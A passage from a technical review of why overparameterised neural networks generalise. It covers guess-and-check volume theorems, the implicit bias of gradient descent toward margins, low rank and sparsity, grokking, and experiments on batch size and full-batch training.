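which is 18% for ε = 10%. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would get 10% of the noisy labels wrong. The figure of 18% is what one would expect from a network that departs from the teacher on a random 10% of inputs. Its answer disagrees with the noisy label when either the network or the label is wrong, but not when both are. Measured against clean labels, its error is 10%. Fitting the noise therefore damages the predictions roughly in proportion to the amount of noise, which researchers call tempered overfitting.

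The theorem requires at least 16 layers, and each hidden layer must exceed the teacher's width by more than about N^(3/4) neurons. With a million examples, that is about 32,000 neurons per layer, or about 15 billion weights in total. The error term is about 2.7 even if its unspecified constant is only 1, so the theorem gives no information at this size. The theorem describes what happens as the training set becomes enormous. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required width may be impractical.

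### Continuous weights

In these proofs, a random weight can equal the teacher's exactly because it has only a few possible values, whereas an exact copy has probability zero when weights are continuous. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version for networks with continuous weights and one hidden layer, but it requires a margin between the training inputs and the points at which the teacher's neurons switch on. For generic random inputs, they found that this margin was close to the limits of numerical precision, so the result was no better than the one for discrete weights.

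In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) removed this restriction for ReLU networks of any depth. The student has width W and depth D, and its weights are drawn uniformly between −M and M. A smaller ReLU network, of width w and depth d, approximates the target to within τ/2. A student fits the data if each of its training outputs is within τ of the label, and its error is the probability that its output on a new input is off by more than τ.

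The construction divides the neurons in each layer of the student into two groups. The first w neurons copy the small network, but each of their weights can lie anywhere in a short interval around the original value. The remaining neurons receive very small weights from the copied ones and have strongly negative threshold terms, so the ReLU sets their output to zero. Their outgoing weights can then vary freely. This produces a region with positive volume in which every student computes almost the same function.

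The length of the intervals determines how large the region is. A small change to an early weight can grow as the signal passes through later layers, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially as the small network gets deeper. Taking logarithms turns this into a factor of d, and the error of a random fit to n examples is at most

Õ(wdWD / n)

The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants, logarithms and the effect of the number of inputs and outputs.

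If a small network has width 10 and depth 3, and a student has width 1,000 and depth 10, the product wdWD is 300,000. The student has about 9 million weights with ten inputs, and close to 10 million with several hundred. Taken literally, the formula would guarantee an error below 10% after 3 million examples, which is fewer than the number of weights.

The omitted factors change this conclusion. In the full theorem, the following expression replaces the factor d:

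(d + 2) ln[16 M w D (d_0 X + 2) / τ], for τ ≤ 1

where d_0 is the number of inputs and X is their largest possible size. With ten inputs, M = X = 1 and τ = 0.01, this is 72 instead of 3. With τ = 10^−6, it is 118. The figure of 300,000 becomes 7 to 12 million, and an error below 10% requires 72 to 118 million examples. Madhow and Wang also multiply by a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. For a student of this size, the theorem therefore gives no guarantee unless there are many more examples than weights.

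The theorem requires fewer examples per weight as the student gets wider, because the bound grows in proportion to W and the number of weights in proportion to W². At a width of 100,000 and τ = 0.01, the student has about 90 billion weights and the theorem requires 7.2 billion examples, times the constant. The theorem can therefore cover overparameterised networks, but only extremely wide ones. It is more useful as an explanation of why good fits occupy so much volume than as an estimate of the error of any real network.

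Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the labels by a limited amount. The proof adds a narrow spike to the target at each changed example, with about m/D spikes in each layer. The rate then becomes Õ(W(wD + m)d / n). This guarantee is useful if only a few labels are wrong, but if a fixed fraction ε is wrong, the bound cannot fall below roughly Wε. For a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, this floor is 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The result for a fixed fraction also needs a student whose depth grows in proportion to the number of examples. Harel and colleagues' limit of 2ε(1 − ε) is far stronger, but it applies only to their binary networks.

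### When the error falls to exactly zero

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, count dimensions instead of volume. Suppose the student is f(x) = (a + b)x + c and the target is 2x + 1. The correct settings satisfy a + b = 2 and c = 1, which is a line in the three-dimensional space of weights. The settings that fit one training example, x = 1 with label 3, form the plane a + b + c = 3, and a random point on this plane is almost never on the line. Adding a second example, x = 2 with label 5, reduces the plane to the correct line, so any setting that fits both examples has zero error.

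In general, each example adds an equation and removes one dimension from the settings that fit but are wrong. It can't remove the settings that compute the target. Once the wrong settings have fewer dimensions than the correct ones, they have zero volume by comparison, and a random fit is correct with probability 1. Yoshida and colleagues proved that this happens, at the latest, when the number of examples reaches

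(dimension of the weight space) − (dimension of the correct settings) + 1

The bound for the example above is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, one more than necessary.

For fully connected networks with a smooth activation function such as tanh, and a teacher of the same depth as the student, the threshold is at most

Σ d*_l (d_(l−1) + 1) + 1

This has nearly the same form as Buzaglo and colleagues' result for ordinary networks, and it also grows with the student's width. If both networks have ten inputs and ten hidden layers, with 10 neurons per layer in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, the student has about 9 million weights and the threshold is about 91,000 examples.

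The theorem has no hidden constants, but it assumes noiseless labels and a fit that is exact to infinitely many decimal places, so each example provides unlimited information. Yoshida and colleagues show that if the weights are only within a distance η of an exact fit, the loss is usually at most (qη)², where q limits how quickly the output changes with the weights and may be very large for a deep network. The argument also does not apply to class labels, because a label such as "cat" restricts only the sign of the output or the order of the scores. Such an example typically reduces the volume of weights that fit the data without removing a dimension.

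For networks without a nonlinear activation function, they obtained a threshold equal to the teacher's number of weights plus one. It does not depend on the student's size, so they conclude that one can use an arbitrarily large model. This result is not very remarkable, because d_0 + 1 typical examples determine a linear function of d_0 inputs with a constant term, and the teacher always has at least that many weights. At the threshold, every network that fits the examples is therefore correct, whether it was found by random drawing, gradient descent or any other method.

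### A task on which width makes random fits worse

All these results are upper bounds on the error, so their growth with width does not prove that wide random networks do worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that they do for matrix factorisation. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, and the model is a product of random weight matrices. The true table has low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, all its rows are multiples of a single row.

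Suppose a rank-one table has the first row (1, 2) and the second row (2, ?). The missing number must be 4. In a model of width 1, the entry in row i and column j is u_i v_j, so every fit gives 4. In a model of width k, each entry is a sum of k such products, divided by √k. As k increases, the four entries of a random model approach independent Gaussian variables with mean 0, by the central limit theorem. In the limit, a random model that fits the three known entries therefore fills in the fourth with a number unrelated to them.

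The theorem covers linear models and activation functions with f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh. With Gaussian weights, the chance that guess and check achieves a low test loss differs from that of a single random draw, made without the data, by at most a constant divided by √k. In a linear model with two weight matrices and suitable measurements, gradient descent from very small starting weights still recovers the table, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width increases. This was the first formal proof that gradient descent can outperform guess and check.

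Depth has the opposite effect. A product of random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the differences grow with each layer. If the second-largest stretch is on average 80% of the largest in each layer, it is about 11% after ten layers and 0.1% after thirty. The product therefore gets closer to rank one. For a linear model with a rank-one target, the probability that a random fit generalises badly falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the depth. This guarantee requires rescaling the product to keep its overall size at 1. It also depends on the target matching the prior, since the deep prior favours rank-one tables.

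Experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. They also showed the same trends for leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover, although gradient descent did less well with it.

The width theorem is consistent with the positive results because it keeps the number of measurements fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas the positive theorems require more examples as the student gets wider. Even with scale factors, four possible values per weight and a target error of 10%, each additional neuron raises the requirement by about 28 examples. For any fixed training set, the positive theorems therefore give no guarantee beyond some width. The width theorem also fixes how closely the model must fit the measurements, so it does not rule out good generalisation if the required fit becomes tighter as the width increases.

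Width is also unlikely to do harm in every task, since the infinite-width Gaussian process of Mingard and colleagues did well on MNIST. Much of the difference comes from the inputs. In matrix factorisation, each column of the table is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two such inputs are uncorrelated, and the activation functions in the theorem keep the correlation at zero through every layer, so one column provides no information about another. Images of the same digit are correlated, and a wide random network can use that similarity, although it cannot use a hidden structure such as low rank.

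### Typical solutions and the ones that algorithms find

The positive theorems describe typical fits, which fill nearly all of the fitting volume. Work on the binary perceptron, a single neuron whose weights are all −1 or +1, shows that a successful training algorithm may never find a typical fit. For random training examples, nearly all the weight settings that fit are isolated, so reaching another one requires flipping a sizeable fraction of the weights at once. In 2015, Carlo Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and co-authors found that there are also rare, dense clusters of fitting settings, and that successful algorithms end up there.

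*Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern for shallow networks more generally. Wide, flat minima exist even for random training data, and fairly simple algorithms reach them although other minima are exponentially more numerous. The paper measures flatness by local entropy, the logarithm of the share of nearby settings that fit the training data at least as well as a given one. In shallow networks, higher local entropy goes with lower test error.

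Suppose a perceptron has 2^300 isolated solutions and 2^200 solutions in a dense cluster. Guess and check would find the cluster about once in 10^30 successes, while a local algorithm might find it every time. This is a counterexample to the basin-size argument that functions with far more volume should also have far larger basins of attraction. Isolated solutions can make up most of the total without a local search reaching any of them, because the search can't detect from the surrounding settings that a solution is near.

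Isolation may not carry over to overparameterised networks. In the weight settings that Buzaglo and colleagues count, the incoming weights of a spare neuron can change freely, so none of those settings is isolated. But the perceptron still shows that a result about typical fits may not apply to trained networks. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that an algorithm that generalises badly must have a substantial chance of landing in an exponentially small part of the fitting volume. Perceptron algorithms do land in such a small part, although the solutions there generalise well.

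Closing the gap requires a limit on the optimiser's bias. If training finds every region at most K times as often as guess and check does, its probability of ending at a network that generalises badly is at most K times those networks' share of the volume. In the earlier example with 21,000 weights, networks with an error of 10% or more make up less than 10^−34 of the volume after 20,000 examples. Even with K = 10^30, training would end at one of them at most about once in 10,000 runs. The volume argument therefore still works when the bias is very large, but in the perceptron the bias grows exponentially with the number of weights. None of the theorems limits K for SGD on a deep network.

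## The bias of gradient descent without noise

For models simpler than deep networks, researchers have worked out exactly which of the many possible fits gradient descent finds. Most of their results concern gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no random batches. Any bias towards particular fits must therefore come from following the slope of the loss, not from batch noise. This bias depends on the loss function, the architecture and the size of the starting weights.

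### The widest margin

A linear classifier gives the input x a score, w·x, and the sign of the score decides between two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Such classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which for one example is

ln(1 + e^(−y w·x))

This loss is above zero for any finite weights. Once every label is right, larger weights still lower it, so gradient descent never arrives at a minimum and the weights keep growing. Only their direction affects the labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After t steps, the weights are

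w(t) = ŵ ln t + remainder

where ŵ has the smallest sum of squares among all weights with y w·x ≥ 1 on every training example. The remainder grows far more slowly than ln t.

The examples nearest the decision boundary come to dominate the gradient because each example contributes roughly e^(−y w·x) to it. If two correctly classified examples have scores of 5 and 10, the first contributes about 150 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000.

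Suppose the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) have the label +1 and their mirror images, (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), have the label −1. Any weight direction between about −18° and 108° classifies all four correctly. Guess and check, with weights drawn from a bell curve, would return a random direction from this range. Gradient descent converges to 45°, the exact middle, from any starting weights. This difference comes from the loss function, because gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss samples exactly from the posterior.

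Gradient descent converges very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. For almost all datasets, the distance to that direction after t steps shrinks as 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that good generalisation need not take that long, because most training examples have a large enough margin much earlier.

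Soudry and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 4,000 passes through the data. They held back some images from training to use for validation.

| Passes | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
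| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory predicts this, because growing weights increase the network's confidence in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. But the table is weak evidence that a widening margin explains generalisation, because nearly all the fall in validation error came while the network was still misclassifying some training examples. The last 3,600 passes reduced the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

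The closest result for deep networks covers homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks qualify if they have no residual connections and no threshold terms after the first hidden layer. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, studied what happens in them once gradient flow reaches a low enough loss. They proved that the direction of the weights converges to a candidate solution of this problem:

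minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f_θ(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The candidate is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, which meets conditions that every optimum must meet but may not be an optimum. Similarly, a point where a curve has zero slope may be a maximum instead of a minimum. Vardi adds that it is unclear whether margin-based bounds on test error are tight enough to explain the performance of real networks.

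### Low-rank solutions

For the squared loss, the standard test case is matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices is trained to fill in a table from some of its entries. The table's singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. In 2017, Suriya Gunasekar and co-authors observed that gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find low-rank tables, even when the weight matrices are large enough to produce any rank. They conjectured that gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. They proved this only when the matrices that define the measurements commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference.

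Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, traced the preference to the speed at which singular values grow. If the matrices start in balance with one another, as they nearly do when all the weights are tiny, each singular value σ changes at the rate

dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) g

where g is the pull of the loss in that direction. Take two singular values of 0.1 and 0.01 with the same pull. In a single matrix they grow equally fast. In a product of two matrices the larger one grows 10 times as fast, in a product of three 22 times and in a product of four 32 times. When all the singular values start near zero, a few of them can therefore grow large enough to fit the data before the others have moved much.

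Arora and colleagues tested this on 100 × 100 tables of rank 5 and rank 10. When few entries were known, products of three or four matrices filled in the rest much more accurately than products of two. The results also counted against the conjecture, because gradient descent found tables with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Effective rank weights large singular values more than small ones.

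*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives an example in which no norm can describe the preference. The table has rows (w, 1) and (1, 0), and only w is unknown. Its two singular values always multiply to 1. They are 1 and 1 for w = 0, and about 10.1 and 0.099 for w = 10, so the table gets closer to rank one as w grows. But every norm also grows without limit as w does, and the nuclear norm is smallest at w = 0. Razin and Cohen proved that gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices, starting from arbitrarily small random weights, sends w towards infinity with a probability of at least 0.5. If gradient flow preferred a small value of any norm, w would have stayed bounded.

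Razin and Cohen found a similar tendency towards low rank in tensor factorisation, which extends the task to arrays with more than two dimensions and corresponds to a type of nonlinear convolutional network. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) adds a theoretical analysis of this case. Ordinary ReLU networks are less well understood. Vardi reports a proof that gradient flow with squared loss does not minimise the rank of the weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks, at least on small datasets. For a single ReLU neuron, no formula based on the final weights can exactly describe which solution gradient flow converges to.

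*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that, in wide matrix factorisation, randomly drawn weights that fit the training data generalise no better than chance, so the bias towards low rank must come from the optimiser.

### A model in which the starting weights choose the solution

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a diagonal linear network, which computes

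f(x) = β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 + …, with β_i = u_i² − v_i²

The weights, u_i and v_i, all start at the same value α, so every β_i starts at zero, whatever α is. Every point on the line β_1 + 2β_2 = 5 fits the single training example used earlier for linear regression, x = (1, 2) with target y = 5.

The slope of the loss with respect to u_i is proportional to u_i itself, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially under gradient flow:

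u_i = α e^(νx_i/2), v_i = α e^(−νx_i/2)

β_i = α² (e^(νx_i) − e^(−νx_i))

Here ν accumulates the remaining error over training. It rises from zero until β_1 + 2β_2 reaches 5. Solving this equation for different α gives the following results.

| Starting value α | Final β_1 | Final β_2 | Growth of u_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 16-fold |
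| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 158-fold |

When the starting weights are large (large α), gradient descent finds (1, 2), the fit with the smallest sum of squares, because ν stays small and both coefficients grow in proportion to their inputs. When they are small, it approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and is sparse, meaning that some coefficients are zero. This happens because ν has to become large, which makes e^(2ν) far greater than e^ν.

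Woodworth and colleagues proved that, for any training data it fits exactly, gradient flow in this model minimises

Q(β) = α² Σ q(β_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q is close to z²/4, which gives the sum of squares. For large z, it grows like |z| ln|z|, which gives nearly the sum of absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues also calculated the fit nearest to the starting weights, and found that it matches the gradient descent fit for very large and very small α but not in between.

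Reaching the sparse limit can require extremely small starting weights. If the example were x = (1.9, 2), starting weights of 0.01 would still give β of about (0.97, 1.58), and making β_1 a hundred times smaller than β_2 would take an α of about 10^−20. Much larger starting weights are enough in deeper versions of the model, where β_i is a difference of cubes or higher powers.

Whether sparsity helps depends on the target. If only 5 of 1,000 coefficients are nonzero, gradient descent needs on the order of 5 × ln 1,000, or about 35, examples when the starting weights are small, and on the order of 1,000 when they are large. If the true rule in the toy example were (1, 2), the large starting weights would do better.

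In this model, the architecture can also produce sparsity without gradient descent. Suppose each u_i and v_i is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation α. The prior density of β then falls roughly as e^(−(|β_1| + |β_2|)/2α²), which also favours a small sum of absolute values. For α = 0.1, guess and check would need about 10^54 draws, but it would give a β_1 of about 0.01, give or take 0.03, which is closer to the sparse solution than gradient descent gets. For α = 10, it would scatter β_1 over tens of units in both directions, while gradient descent from equal starting weights finds (1, 2). The optimiser therefore matters most when the weights are large.

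### The kernel and feature-learning regimes

The two ends of the table are examples of two general training regimes. At α = 10, the network is in the kernel regime, where the weights change so little that it behaves like a linear model with a fixed neural tangent kernel (NTK). At α = 0.01, training makes u_2 about 158 times larger, and the network becomes far more sensitive to x_2 than to x_1. The NTK changes along with the weights in this feature-learning regime, which Woodworth and colleagues call "rich".

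Width can also push a network into the kernel regime. For a product of two matrices with k hidden neurons and random starting weights of standard deviation α, Woodworth and colleagues found the transition near α²k = 1. They tested this on 10 × 10 rank-one matrices with 60 known entries. Gradient descent recovered the missing entries when α²k was well below the transition. When α²k was well above it, gradient descent fitted the known entries but left the missing ones at their random starting values.

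Common initialisation rules set α² to about 1/k or 2/k, close to this boundary. In experiments with ReLU networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that the standard starting weights also left the networks just outside the kernel regime. They consider this a sensible compromise. Smaller starting weights may improve generalisation, but training starts more slowly because the weights are closer to the point where they are all zero and the gradient vanishes.

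Initialisation plays a part in both explanations of generalisation. The relative sizes of the starting weights, which Woodworth and colleagues call their shape, help determine which functions random networks compute and, in the kernel regime, also determine which solution gradient descent reaches. In the toy example, starting u_1 and v_1 at twice the value of u_2 and v_2 changes the solution reached from large starting weights from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), but the solution reached from small starting weights remains (0, 2.5).

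The overall scale has a different role. It changes no labels in a ReLU classifier whose threshold terms start at zero, so both the prior P(f) and the posterior P_B(f|S) stay the same. Yet the scale can change where gradient descent ends. If it changes the test error of such a network, the difference must come from training. (This reasoning does not apply to Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks, whose prior depends on the scale.)

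### Large starting weights and delayed generalisation

Woodworth and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons. They trained it on all 60,000 MNIST training images with SGD and chose the best learning rate for each scale. Every network reached 100% training accuracy and a loss below 0.00001. The test error was about 1.4% when the starting weights were at most twice the standard size, and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times the standard size. Training only the output layer gave 2.7%, so very large starting weights removed most of the benefit of training the hidden layer.

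The posterior over labels is the same for both scales, so training accounts for the gap of one percentage point, which is about 40% of the errors that the network makes with large weights. Even the worse network does far better than guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time, but we cannot tell from this experiment how much of that success comes from the architecture. A deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed a similar dependence on scale. The effect was much larger in Peleg and Hein's comparison of starting weights, which used only 16 training images.

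Large starting weights can also delay good generalisation rather than prevent it. With the logistic loss, gradient flow on a homogeneous network eventually reaches a KKT point of the margin problem from any start that gets the loss low enough, but this can take a very long time. Vardi describes an analysis of diagonal networks in which training stops at a fixed loss, such as 10^−10. If the starting weights are large relative to that target, the network is still at the kernel-regime solution when training stops, although further training would move it towards a sparse one. If the true rule is sparse, such a network fits the training data early but predicts well only after much more training.

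Researchers call this pattern grokking. Alethea Power and co-authors at OpenAI described it in 2022 in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. In one case, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on held-out problems took close to a million steps to reach a similar level. Later that year, Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark produced a similar delay on MNIST by greatly enlarging the starting weights. In 2023, Kaifeng Lyu and co-authors proved that, in homogeneous networks, large starting weights and slight weight decay can hold training at a kernel solution for a long time before it switches abruptly to a solution with small weights or a wide margin.

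Grokking is good evidence that fitting the training data is not always enough for generalisation, since the network makes almost no training errors both before and after its generalisation improves. But it is weaker evidence for the bias of plain gradient descent, because weight decay, an explicit penalty, helps cause the improvement in these MNIST experiments and in the proof.

### Simple patterns first

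Even without such a delay, networks learn some patterns before others. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and co-authors trained ReLU networks to reproduce sums of sine waves. The networks fitted the slowly varying waves first, even when the rapidly varying ones were larger. This tendency is called spectral bias. In the same year, Dimitris Kalimeris and co-authors found that a linear classifier could account for almost all of what a network learned early in training, and that the network kept this part as it learned more complex patterns. Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt reported in 2023 that image networks first rely on the averages and covariances of the pixels in each class and use more complicated statistics only later.

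The NTK explains this order in the kernel regime. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples and Θ the table of NTK values for each pair of them. Gradient flow on the squared loss gives

de/dt = −Θ e

Suppose the training set contains two photographs, and the kernel value is 1 between each photograph and itself and 0.9 between the two. The average of their errors then shrinks at a rate of 1.9, and the difference between their errors shrinks at a rate of 0.1. These rates are the eigenvalues of Θ. After one unit of time, training has removed 85% of the average error but only 10% of the difference. The network therefore learns what similar photographs have in common faster than it learns what distinguishes them. With more examples, each eigenvector of Θ is a pattern of errors that shrinks at the rate given by its eigenvalue.

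In the kernel regime, most of this bias comes from the architecture, because the architecture, the starting distribution and the inputs determine the eigenvalues before training begins. The prior has much the same bias. If the outputs of random networks on the two photographs each had a variance of 1 and their correlation were 0.9, their sum would have a variance of 3.8 and their difference a variance of 0.2, again a ratio of 19 to 1. The NNGP and the NTK are different kernels, so the numbers do not match exactly in real networks, but pairs of similar images usually have high values in both. The failure of Teney and colleagues' sine-wave network, whose prior did not favour low frequencies, fits this account.

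The order of learning does not by itself explain why a network generalises after it has fitted everything. Once the training error is zero, the network has learned the slow patterns as well as the fast ones. What matters then is how it fills in the gaps between examples, and in the kernel regime the eigenvalues influence this too. Starting from a function that is zero everywhere, gradient descent finds the fit that minimises

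Σ c_i²/λ_i

where c_i is the amount of pattern i in the function, now taken over all inputs, and λ_i is its eigenvalue. Patterns that the network learns slowly are therefore also expensive to include in the final function.

In the feature-learning regime, the kernel changes during training, so its initial eigenvalues no longer determine the result. In the toy example, the initial kernel is proportional to the dot product x·x′ for every α. It correctly predicts the solution (1, 2) for large starting weights, but not the sparse solution that gradient descent finds from small ones.

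### Measuring the bias of a deep network

For most deep networks nobody has a formula like Q(β). Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to estimate one from the trained weights. Their method treats the final weights as if they minimised the loss L plus a hidden penalty R. At such a minimum the two slopes cancel:

−∇L(θ) = ∇R(θ)

The researcher chooses a family of penalties, such as λ‖θ‖², and finds the λ that comes closest to satisfying this equation for all the weights at once.

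For example, take a model with a single weight and the loss ½(w − 5)². If training starts at 0 and stops early at w = 4, the slope of the loss there is −1. A penalty of ½λw² has a slope of 4λ at the same point, so the two slopes cancel when λ = 0.25, and minimising the loss with this penalty gives w = 4. Some λ always works for one weight, but in a network with millions of weights the same λ has to work for every weight, so a good fit is not guaranteed.

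The method recovered known penalties on the weights, as well as the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression. Rudoler and colleagues also used it to estimate the effect of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, in deep nonlinear networks. A further check is to remove the training feature being studied, such as dropout, add the estimated penalty to the loss and see whether retraining leads to the same weights. Rudoler and colleagues warn that it may not, even when the slopes match closely.

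The method is less suited to explaining why training reaches one exact fit rather than another. If training fully minimises the loss, ∇L is zero, and the final weights contain no information about which penalty, if any, selected them. The method also requires guessing the right family of penalties, and the results for matrix factorisation and single ReLU neurons show that a suitable one may not exist.

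## Gradient noise, step size and the choice of optimiser

Unlike gradient flow, practical training has batch noise, takes steps of finite size and often uses an update rule, such as Adam, that alters the gradient before applying it. Each of these effects can occur without the others, although people often call all three "the bias of SGD". For example, gradient descent on the whole training set takes finite steps but has no batch noise.

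A step of SGD with batch loss L_B shows where the noise enters:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ) + η [∇L(θ) − ∇L_B(θ)]

The bracket is the noise. It averages to zero over all possible batches and shrinks as the batch grows.

### Large batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared batches of 256 examples with batches of 10% of the training set. They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving. Large batches lowered the test accuracy of every network, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. A deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 89.24% with small batches and 87.26% with large ones. The small batches therefore contributed about 2 of the 79 percentage points by which this network beat random guessing.

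Keskar and colleagues proposed that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima and towards flat ones. They measured how much the loss could rise within a small box around the final weights, and found that it could rise about 9 to 220 times as much after large-batch training as after small-batch training. This result is a correlation, and the usual objection to flatness applies to it.

The two kinds of training also differed in the number of steps, because a batch of 128 gives 32 times as many steps as a batch of 4,096 for the same number of passes through the data. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, trained large-batch networks for as many steps as small-batch ones. They also used larger steps and calculated batch normalisation over small groups of images. The last column of the table gives the uncorrected loss of accuracy as a share of the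 small-batch network's advantage over guessing.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Large batch, corrected | Share of advantage lost without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 98.53% | 1% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 93.07% | 8% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 93.03% | 10% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 63.20% | 16% |
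| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 73.57% | 8% |

The corrections closed the gap almost completely, so small batches are not essential, but noise may still be necessary. The variance of the noise in one step is proportional to η²/B, where η is the step size and B is the batch size. Hoffer and colleagues increased the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size to keep this variance the same. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), increasing the step size in direct proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up, preserved accuracy on ImageNet for batches of up to 8,192 images.

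### Training without batch noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues removed batch noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient computed over all 50,000 images at every step.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
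| Full batch, ten times as many passes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and steps twice as large | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with a stronger version of the penalty | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping limits the gradient's length without changing its direction, which prevents very large steps. With clipping, full-batch training reached a training loss similar to SGD's. Much of the initial 20-point gap was therefore due to a failure to fit the training data, rather than a difference in generalisation between equally good fits.

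The penalty in the last two rows adds to the loss the squared length of the gradient on each fixed block of the training set. This term comes from a theory of SGD's own bias, so Geiping and colleagues replaced that bias with an explicit copy. Their experiment therefore shows that the random noise is unnecessary, but it does not show that training can do without the preference the noise produces.

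Even without the penalty, full-batch training was 84 percentage points more accurate than guessing, compared with 86 for SGD. Adding the penalty and the larger steps removed about 30% of the remaining errors. That is a substantial gain when comparing good networks, but only a small part of the generalisation that needs explaining. These runs also used weight decay and randomly flipped and cropped images. To remove this randomness in the images too, Geiping and colleagues stored ten altered copies of each image before training. Full-batch training with the penalty then reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD reached 95.20%.

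Two other results suggest that randomness is not the important part of small-batch training. SGD scored 95.25% when it used the same batches in the same order on every pass, while adding simple random noise to the full gradient gave at most 79.25%.

### Training on each example once

Language models mostly train on each piece of text once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether batch noise helps in this setting. They trained a ResNet-18 on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and a small GPT-2 with 124 million weights on web text. They compared networks trained with different batch sizes after the same number of steps.

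Small batches eventually gave better test results when the networks trained repeatedly on a smaller dataset, but large batches were consistently better when each example appeared only once. A third experiment, on ImageNet, showed the same pattern, although it only imitated single-pass training by using ten passes over randomly altered images.

To check whether small batches had still led the networks to a different kind of solution, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2 with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps. The loss fell sharply and then followed nearly the same curve as in a run with large batches from the start, but with a delay. After the switch, the network's output probabilities on test data differed from those of a large-batch network with the same loss by about as much as those of two large-batch networks with different starting weights differed from each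 other. These results suggest that noise mainly slows progress along a path that gradient descent would follow without it.

Batch noise is therefore unlikely to explain why models trained in a single pass predict well. But such models do not pose the overparameterisation puzzle in its original form, because each batch tests the network on new examples and memorising old ones helps little. The experiment also does not rule out a bias from following the gradient, since every run followed it.

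### What a finite step adds

A finite step has a bias even without noise. Gradient flow keeps adjusting its direction as the slope changes, whereas gradient descent follows the initial slope for the whole step. After a time η, gradient flow reaches, to second order,

θ − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L

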